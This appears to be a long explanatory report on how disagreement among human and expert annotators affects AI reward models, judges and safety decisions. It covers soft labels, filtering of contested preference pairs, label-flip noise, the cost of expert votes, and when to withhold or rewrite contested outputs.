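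Soft labels can also make a model less certain than it should be. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

The evidence is weaker for reward models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training reward models on every annotator's label didn't help them recognise pairs on which annotators disagreed, so label distributions could help less in preference training than the image results suggest.

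### More items or more labels per item

A fixed budget can buy one label on many items or several labels on fewer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for training AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. One version of each judge was trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, and another on 50,000 pairs with one label each.

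The single-label version was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a voter picks a given answer, and y is 1 if the voter picks it and 0 otherwise. On a pair where votes split 55/45, always predicting 100% for the more popular answer gets an average reward of 0.55, while predicting 55% gets an average of 0.75. A judge that can't anticipate individual votes therefore does best by predicting the true share.

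With both language models tested, the single-label version did better than the version with ten labels per pair. For Gemma-2-9B, its squared error in the predicted share was 0.076 rather than 0.097, and it agreed with the majority 87% of the time rather than 83%. But a different reward for the single-label judges removed most of this advantage with Gemma and all of it with Qwen-2.5-7B.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading labels out, because the version with ten labels used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash simulating randomly chosen people. Still, the comparison suggests that a judge can learn about disagreement from single labels if they cover many similar items and the training doesn't reward false certainty.

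### Removing ambiguous and difficult pairs

Dataset makers already filter out much of the disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per item, kept the three that agreed most and excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three closest annotations, removed items where even those three differed widely, and left overall ties out of reward model training.

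Keeping the three closest of five votes can hide disagreement completely. If there are only two possible answers, at least three of any five votes must match, so every item looks unanimous. The HelpSteer scales have more than two options, so some disagreement remains.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify bad preference labels without collecting more votes. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations. For each pair of answers, they averaged the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards across the ten models. They then split the pairs into ten groups by this average and trained a new reward model on each group.

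Training on the two groups with the lowest averages, where the models tended to prefer the rejected answer, produced reward models that did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels on these pairs made the pairs useful, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Training on the next two groups, with averages near zero, produced reward models that were right about half the time. In one pair from these groups, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want.

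GPT-4's labels supported this sorting. On separate pairs, they matched the original labels for 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of pairs near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. But a model that agrees with the majority would also mark a sincere minority vote as an error, and reversing such votes makes a 55/45 split look unanimous.

Other studies use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs by difficulty, measured as their loss under models trained on other parts of the data. Training on only the easier half of the UltraFeedback dataset, in order from easy to hard, raised win rates by 9–16% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

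Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset didn't help, so Gao and colleagues concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. Contested pairs could still be the cause, because reversing a label doesn't improve it when neither answer is clearly better. However, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, so some of the hard pairs probably had an answer that a more capable model could learn.

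Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs for which an already trained model shows the smallest preference for the chosen answer, including pairs where it prefers the rejected one. Reward models trained on these pairs beat ones trained on a random 10% on all four datasets, for example by 73.3% to 70.2% on UltraFeedback. Training on all the data was still better on three of the four.

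The two studies disagree even though a pair with a small or negative preference for the chosen answer also has a high loss. One possible reason is that only one study used models trained on the dataset they scored. Gao and colleagues' models had learned from that dataset, so a high loss could mean that a pair contradicts the rest of it. Qi and colleagues' model was trained on other data, so a small gap could mean that a pair contains something new to learn.

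A team can also keep hard pairs but train on them differently. DPO depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can lower the probability of both. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use DPO on the easy pairs and then train the model to imitate the preferred answer in the hard ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 9.4% to 14.4%. But the win rate on another test, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, and the AlpacaEval gain disappeared when they treated more pairs as hard.

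Most other studies found clear pairs more useful for training. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned more from the half of the pairs with the lowest loss than from the half whose loss varied most. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that DPO training on pairs with small reward differences gave poor results, although it never left the model worse than before training.

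None of these selection rules uses repeated human votes to measure disagreement. UltraFeedback's margins, for instance, are differences between AI ratings. Reward models often score pairs that people disagree on like clear wins. Filtering by margin may therefore keep a pair that sharply divides people and remove two equally good answers that nobody feels strongly about. These experiments are better evidence about difficult pairs than about contested ones.

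### Random flips and systematic disagreement

Reward models can tolerate many random labeling errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 30% of pairs from four preference datasets. Reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The researchers overstate this tolerance when they describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave the model right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

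Random flips weaken the majority without reversing it. If someone flips a share ε of the labels, the share for an answer changes from p to p′:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping 30% of labels turns a 95% majority into 68% and a 55% majority into 52%. The model can still learn which answer is more popular, but it needs roughly six times as many labels to detect a small majority. Consistent with this arithmetic, Shen and colleagues found that confidence moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the models trained on the original labels were overconfident.

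Systematic disagreement doesn't average out. Suppose 30% of the labels concern medical answers and come from people who always prefer the shorter answer, while most of the labeller pool prefers the longer one. The reward model would learn the wrong rule for medicine with high confidence, and more labels from the same people would increase that confidence. It could still score well overall because the other 70% of the labels are correct.

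The effect of contested items therefore depends on who labels them. If a team assigns labellers at random, single votes on similar items reflect how opinion divides in the pool, but if one person labels every question about gifts, the reward model learns that person's taste. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that crowdsourced projects often set no limit on how many items one person labels, so the data may mainly reflect the most prolific workers. Shen and colleagues flipped labels independently of the content, so their results provide little evidence about this problem.

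### The case against filtering

Fleisig and colleagues argue that majority votes and filters treat minority opinions as errors. They cite evidence that combined labels disproportionately match those of white annotators, and interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. An annotator whose labels differ from the average may know more about the subject, for example because they belong to a group that a comment insults.

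Suppose a fifth of the pool sees a danger in some answers that the rest consider safe. The table shows how often the training labels for those answers would be "dangerous".

| Treatment | Labels saying "dangerous" |
|---|---|
| One label per item | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10% |
| Majority of eleven | 1% |
| Only items with three matching votes | 1.5% |

Collecting more votes makes the minority less visible if the team keeps only the winning label. This matters for safety because the people who object may have noticed a real hazard. However, Fleisig and colleagues' position paper doesn't test whether filtering makes models less safe.

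Filtering also removes the kind of borderline items that will come up in use. People will keep asking about gifts and running routines, but a reward model trained only on clear pairs has had no training targets near 50%. If it confidently scores long answers higher, a language model trained on its scores will write long answers to those questions too.

But single labels don't represent the minority well either. If the reward model averages them, it predicts that 80% would call the answers safe, and a language model trained to maximise its reward will still follow the majority. If the reward model memorises them, it reproduces the minority's labels on whichever items that group happened to label. In both cases, developers don't learn who objected or why. The argument against filtering is therefore strongest when a team already has several votes on an item and is about to throw some of them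 away.

Kraus and Kroll recommend correcting disagreement about observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, and preserving disagreement that depends on people's own beliefs, such as whether language is sexist. By this rule, a team should correct a mistaken vote on the lemma but keep both views of the necklace. Fleisig and colleagues suggest catching careless labellers with control items on which no reasonable person could disagree, instead of removing everyone who differs from the majority.

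A team with several labels per item should train on the distribution of those labels. If its software accepts only one label per item, the team should draw one of them at random on each training pass. Soft labels can also come from an AI model's scores, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes, but AI judges are often as decisive about pairs that divide people as about clear ones. If an item has only one label and is probably contested, leaving it out of training loses little. The team should still keep a random sample of these items for testing and check which subjects the filter removes most often. If it removes most of the questions about when to refuse a request, the reward model will have almost no examples showing that people disagree about refusals.

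## Whether contested outputs deserve expert time

Several votes on a contested item can improve training, but experts charge for each one. If 95% of experts would give the same verdict, one label matches the majority view 95% of the time. If they split 55 to 45, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to be as reliable. For fairly even splits, the number needed is roughly

n = 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

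where p is the majority's share of the pool. Halving the majority's lead roughly quadruples the number of labels.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the pay recruiters advertise for work on AI models. In the four weeks to December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. The table uses that rate and the 45 minutes per proof in *QEDBENCH*.

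| How experts split | Labels for 95% reliability | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 1 | 0.75 | $68 |
| 80/20 | 7 | 5 | $473 |
| 70/30 | 15 | 11 | $1,013 |
| 60/40 | 65 | 49 | $4,388 |
| 55/45 | 270 | 203 | $18,225 |

These cost estimates are rough because advertised rates vary widely. Median rates for medicine and nursing range from $37 to $180 an hour across platforms, and PYMNTS reports offers of $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. A developer probably pays more than the advertised rate, because the platform also has to make money.

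A team can cut the cost by stopping once one verdict leads by 15 votes. The 55/45 item then needs about 136 labels on average, which cost roughly $9,200.

The answer is also worth less when experts are closely divided. One label on the lemma costs $68 and raises the chance that another expert will agree with the team's verdict from 50% to 90.5%. For the 55/45 item, 270 labels cost $18,225 and raise that chance from 50% to only 54.5%.

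### Experts as weighted coins

Another reason to skip contested items, given by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, is that they barely distinguish experts from people who are guessing. The paper models each expert's answer as a weighted coin toss, with the chance of matching the majority answer, and so the expert's expected accuracy, equal to the majority's share. On 100 questions that split experts 60 to 40, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If the questions split them 90 to 10, the chance is over 99%.

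The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine kinds of finding. Three other radiologists agreed with the first group's majority 95% of the time when that group was nearly or completely unanimous, and 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%, when it had split three to two.

The same effect can make a weak model look like an expert. When the five radiologists agreed about whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube, the other three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. When the five were closely split, the other three scored 0.72 and four models averaged 0.76. The models' scores had hardly changed, but the radiologists' scores fell because the majority they had to match was much less predictable.

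To tell whether a reviewer is an expert or is guessing between two verdicts, a team needs about six items if they split the pool 95 to 5, but about 200 if they split it 60 to 40. With those numbers of items, the expected difference in accuracy between an expert and a guesser is twice its standard error.

This argument is limited because it assumes the majority is right. The retinal specialists described earlier found 25 cases of disease that their own majority vote had missed. If a biopsy or a computer-checked proof can show who was right, a contested item may be an excellent test of expertise. When no such check exists, Elangovan and colleagues count an adjudicator as one more expert, and a different adjudicator could break the tie the other way.

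### Questions that ten labels can answer

A team needs 270 labels only if it wants to know which side of a 55/45 split is larger. A cautious team would want to withhold an answer whether 45% or 55% of physicians would call it dangerous. If it asks ten physicians about each answer and withholds those that at least two call dangerous, it will withhold 98% of the answers that 45% of physicians consider dangerous, along with 9% of those that only 5% consider dangerous. At five minutes per label and $180 an hour, the ten labels cost $150.

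When dangerous outputs are rare, one expert's objection is weak evidence that an output is dangerous. Suppose a majority of experts would call 1% of outputs dangerous, and each expert matches the majority on 90% of outputs. By the formula in Elangovan and colleagues, the majority would agree with only 8% of one expert's flags. That figure rises to 45% if a second expert independently flags the same output, and to 88% if a third does too. A team should still read the first expert's reason before overruling the objection, because that expert may have noticed a hazard the others missed.

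Random sampling can leave out the people most likely to notice a hazard. If 5% of the pool belongs to a group that an output might insult, ten random reviewers will include nobody from that group 60% of the time. The team would need 59 random reviewers to be 95% sure of including one, so it would do better to invite someone from the group. Fleisig and colleagues recommend recruiting extra people from underrepresented groups, though they warn that such requests can burden those groups without bringing them a better service.

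A team also can't skip contested items until it knows which ones they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs split experts 55 to 45 and the other 800 split them 95 to 5. If two experts disagree about an output, the chance that it is one of the 200 rises from 20% to 57%. If two more experts also disagree with each other, the chance is 87%. Four labels are often enough to recognise a closely divided item, and the team can then stop collecting labels for it. But the team would miss about half of the 200, because their first two reviewers would happen to agree.

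### Withholding outputs and buying labels

A team should rank outputs by the judge's ignorance, as BALD does, when it is buying labels to train that judge. When it is deciding what to withhold from users, it should usually count ambiguity as well, as in the weighted rule of Paplhám and colleagues, because a bad answer is no better for the user when experts disagree about it.

The next table applies this to the three items from the first section, about which the AI judge is equally unsure. It shows the chance that another expert would object to the output. The last column assumes that the team has learned exactly how the pool splits and that at least half of the pool favours the output.

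| Item | No labels | One approving label | Split known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof step | 50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Borderline medical answer | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Short or long necklace answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If releasing a bad output is r times as bad as withholding a good one, the team should release an output when the chance of an objection is below 1 / (1 + r). Suppose r is 5 for the proof and the medical answer, so the limit is 17%. One approving label is enough to release the proof step. No number of labels would bring the medical answer below the limit, because a fifth of physicians would still object. A disappointing answer about the necklace does little harm, so suppose r is one-fifth. The limit is then 83%, and the team can release either answer without asking anybody.

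So the proof step should be labeled first, and the medical answer has the strongest case for being withheld. More votes won't make that answer acceptable, but an expert could rewrite it to explain why physicians disagree and what a patient should ask their own doctor. That version might satisfy most of the objectors.

### Disputes that expose unclear rules

Some outputs are contested because the rules for judging them are vague or contradictory. An expert who fixes one of these rules can settle many outputs at once. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between AI models to look for such rules in a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's models should behave.

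In one study, language models wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from four developers answered each request. Another model scored how strongly every answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

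Three AI judges then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five answers failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where those models disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, the specification required models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricted risky information. A model given a risky request with a plausible research purpose would break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

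The judges also disagreed with one another, with pairs giving the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer followed the rules because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. A sentence in the specification could settle what "accuracy" covers in a way that another vote would not.

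Disagreement between models only suggests which cases to check, though. Even among the requests with the most disagreement, more than 90% had at least one passing answer out of five. AI judges decided which answers passed, and the requests were designed to create conflicts, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. An expert would need to read the flagged cases to find out whether the rule, the models or the judges were at fault.

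### What to ask for besides a vote

An expert who has spent 45 minutes judging whether a proof is valid could also estimate how colleagues would divide on the question. If such estimates typically miss by 15 percentage points, one estimate is about as precise as polling eleven experts on an evenly split item. Experts may overestimate how many colleagues share their view, so a team should compare some estimates with real votes before relying on them.

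Reviewers also need a way to say they can't judge an item. Fleisig and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and space for comments, which let a reviewer name the missing fact instead of guessing. They cite a survey of crowd workers in which more than half wanted extra context on confusing tasks and over two-thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for.

The most useful thing experts can add may be their reasons. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on turning experts' reasons into better labelling rules. Two education specialists had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of definitions and examples for sorting what mathematics tutors say into 29 teaching moves or none. The researchers had six language models from different developers apply the first version of the codebook to 6,595 new utterances. They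 then used the cases where the models disagreed to guide three ways of consulting the experts.

In the first, the experts edited GPT-5.6 Sol's proposed changes to the codebook. In the second, they answered the model's questions about recurring confusions. In the third, without seeing the models' answers, each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and explained every choice. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook from those explanations. The researchers then had the six models apply each codebook to 4,032 other utterances and compared the models' combined labels with those the experts had agreed on.

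| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no revision | – | 53.4% |
| AI model alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the AI model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision | Six months | 57.8% |

Editing the AI model's draft brought almost no improvement. The model could detect when a case was on the border between two labels, but it had no information about which one the experts would choose. Labels with reasons supplied that information. They helped most with the ten labels on which the models had disagreed most, where F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568, compared with 0.429 for the experts' own revision.

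The comparison between three hours and six months is too generous because both experts wrote their explanations after finishing the six-month project, on which each estimated spending about 300 hours. They also tried the three methods in the same order and gave reasons last, when they had the most practice. New experts might have much less to say about the same 60 cases.

All three methods used disputed cases, so the experiment can't show whether explanations of randomly chosen cases would have worked as well. The experts also discussed their differences until they agreed, so the disputed cases were not contested in the sense used here. The study therefore supports spending expert time on unclear rules, but provides little evidence about items on which experts remain divided. It involved only two experts and one project, so even that finding needs repeating.

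### When AI safety researchers disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for a task on which experts often remain divided. It tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

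Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. We would expect that rate if every comparison split the field about 62 to 38. A majority vote would then need more than 40 researchers per comparison to be 95% reliable, four times as many as took part.

Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only when researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on 65 comparisons. The improvement from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise therefore reflects both discussion and the exclusion of less confident judgements.

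Transcripts of the discussions show what the researchers disagreed about:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| They made different predictions, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
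| They valued importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

A language model sorted the transcripts, so these shares are rough. A second reading, a literature search or clearer writing could often remove the first four causes, which total 37%. Settling the different predictions would require running the experiment. The 21% that came from different values would remain even if everyone knew how the research would turn out.

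To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, or 83% by a stricter estimate from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels.

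The scoring and discussion sessions add up to about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for each usable pair. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a test with clear answers. But a model that matched researchers on these pairs would still be untested on closer comparisons, which are common when people choose what to study. Researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and might agree more with more time.

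### Who should decide questions of value

Physicians can use their expertise to settle how likely a side effect is, but not whether a patient should accept that risk for less pain. A team can separate these questions by having physicians check the facts in an AI's answer and asking patients whether it presents the choice fairly. If the team asks physicians only whether the answer is "good", their labels will mix medical knowledge with their own tolerance for risk.

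Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of approaches from "expert-driven" to "democratic". Labellers without medical training would be an unreasonable choice for a task that needs medical knowledge, but everyone in a community has a stake in its norms. Majority voting is at the democratic end because it counts every vote equally, including those of people the decision doesn't affect. Fleisig and colleagues ask teams to choose a position openly so that others can challenge it. A position that nobody chose, such as "whoever was available on the labelling platform", is harder to defend or change.

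The wording of the question also affects the labels. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people either described material, such as a photograph of an outfit, or judged whether it broke a rule. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say it had the features the code prohibited. A team that collects factual labels and applies the rule automatically will therefore be stricter than the same people would be if they judged violations directly. Reviewers should know if their labels will have consequences for someone.

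In some cases, one answer can satisfy both sides. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of one annotator who prefers an answer because it is not discriminatory and another who prefers a different answer because it is concise. A third answer could be both concise and non-discriminatory. For the necklace, a two-sentence reply that offers more detail might please most readers.

Personalised answers would also give each reader the length they like. But personalisation would turn the harder disputes into disputes about when it is appropriate. Adjusting a scientific explanation to a student's level is helpful, but changing the facts to match a user's false beliefs is not.

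When one policy has to apply to everybody, such as a policy on when to refuse requests, somebody has to be responsible for it. Experts can describe the likely consequences of each option, and the people affected can say how much those consequences matter to them. The developer then decides, publishes its reasons and records how people were divided. After that, one or two expert labels are often enough to check whether an output follows the policy.

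### Matching the action to the cause

The table sets out what to do once a team has some idea why an item is uncertain.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do with the output | What to ask of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks knowledge | Experts agree on similar items | Hold it until an expert has checked it | One label, or up to three if a mistake would be costly |
| Careless labelling | A reviewer changes the label on a second look | Use the corrected label | A fresh label, without discussion |
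| Missing information | Verdicts change when someone clarifies the prompt | Ask the user | Name the missing fact if only an expert would notice it, then label |
| Unclear rule | Reviewers read the same rule differently | Follow the safer reading for now | Label some disputed cases with reasons, then revise the rule |
| Different predictions | Experts expect different results | State the uncertainty | Estimate how colleagues would divide, and suggest a test |
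| Taste, with low stakes | Reasons concern length or style | Release it | Nothing, apart from occasional checks |
| Lasting disagreement, with high stakes | Several informed experts still object | Withhold or rewrite it | About ten labels, including some from people it could harm |
| Different values | Experts agree on the facts but weigh them differently | Follow the published policy | Set out the facts and options for whoever decides |

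A team often won't know at first why an output is contested. It can start by asking the prompt's author what they meant, which takes no expert time, and then get two independent labels, each with a sentence of explanation. If the labels differ, the explanations will often show whether one reviewer made a mistake, the two read a rule differently, or they want different things. A pilot on the team's own outputs will show which of these causes is most common.

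Part of the budget should go to outputs that the judge is sure about, because no row of the table covers a confident mistake. Suppose a team has 100 hours for proofs, enough for about 133 labels. If one in ten of the outputs that the judge passed with high confidence is wrong, labeling 20 of them at random gives the team an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. At $90 an hour, those 20 labels cost $1,350, about a thirteenth of the cost of finding the majority view on a single 55/45 item.
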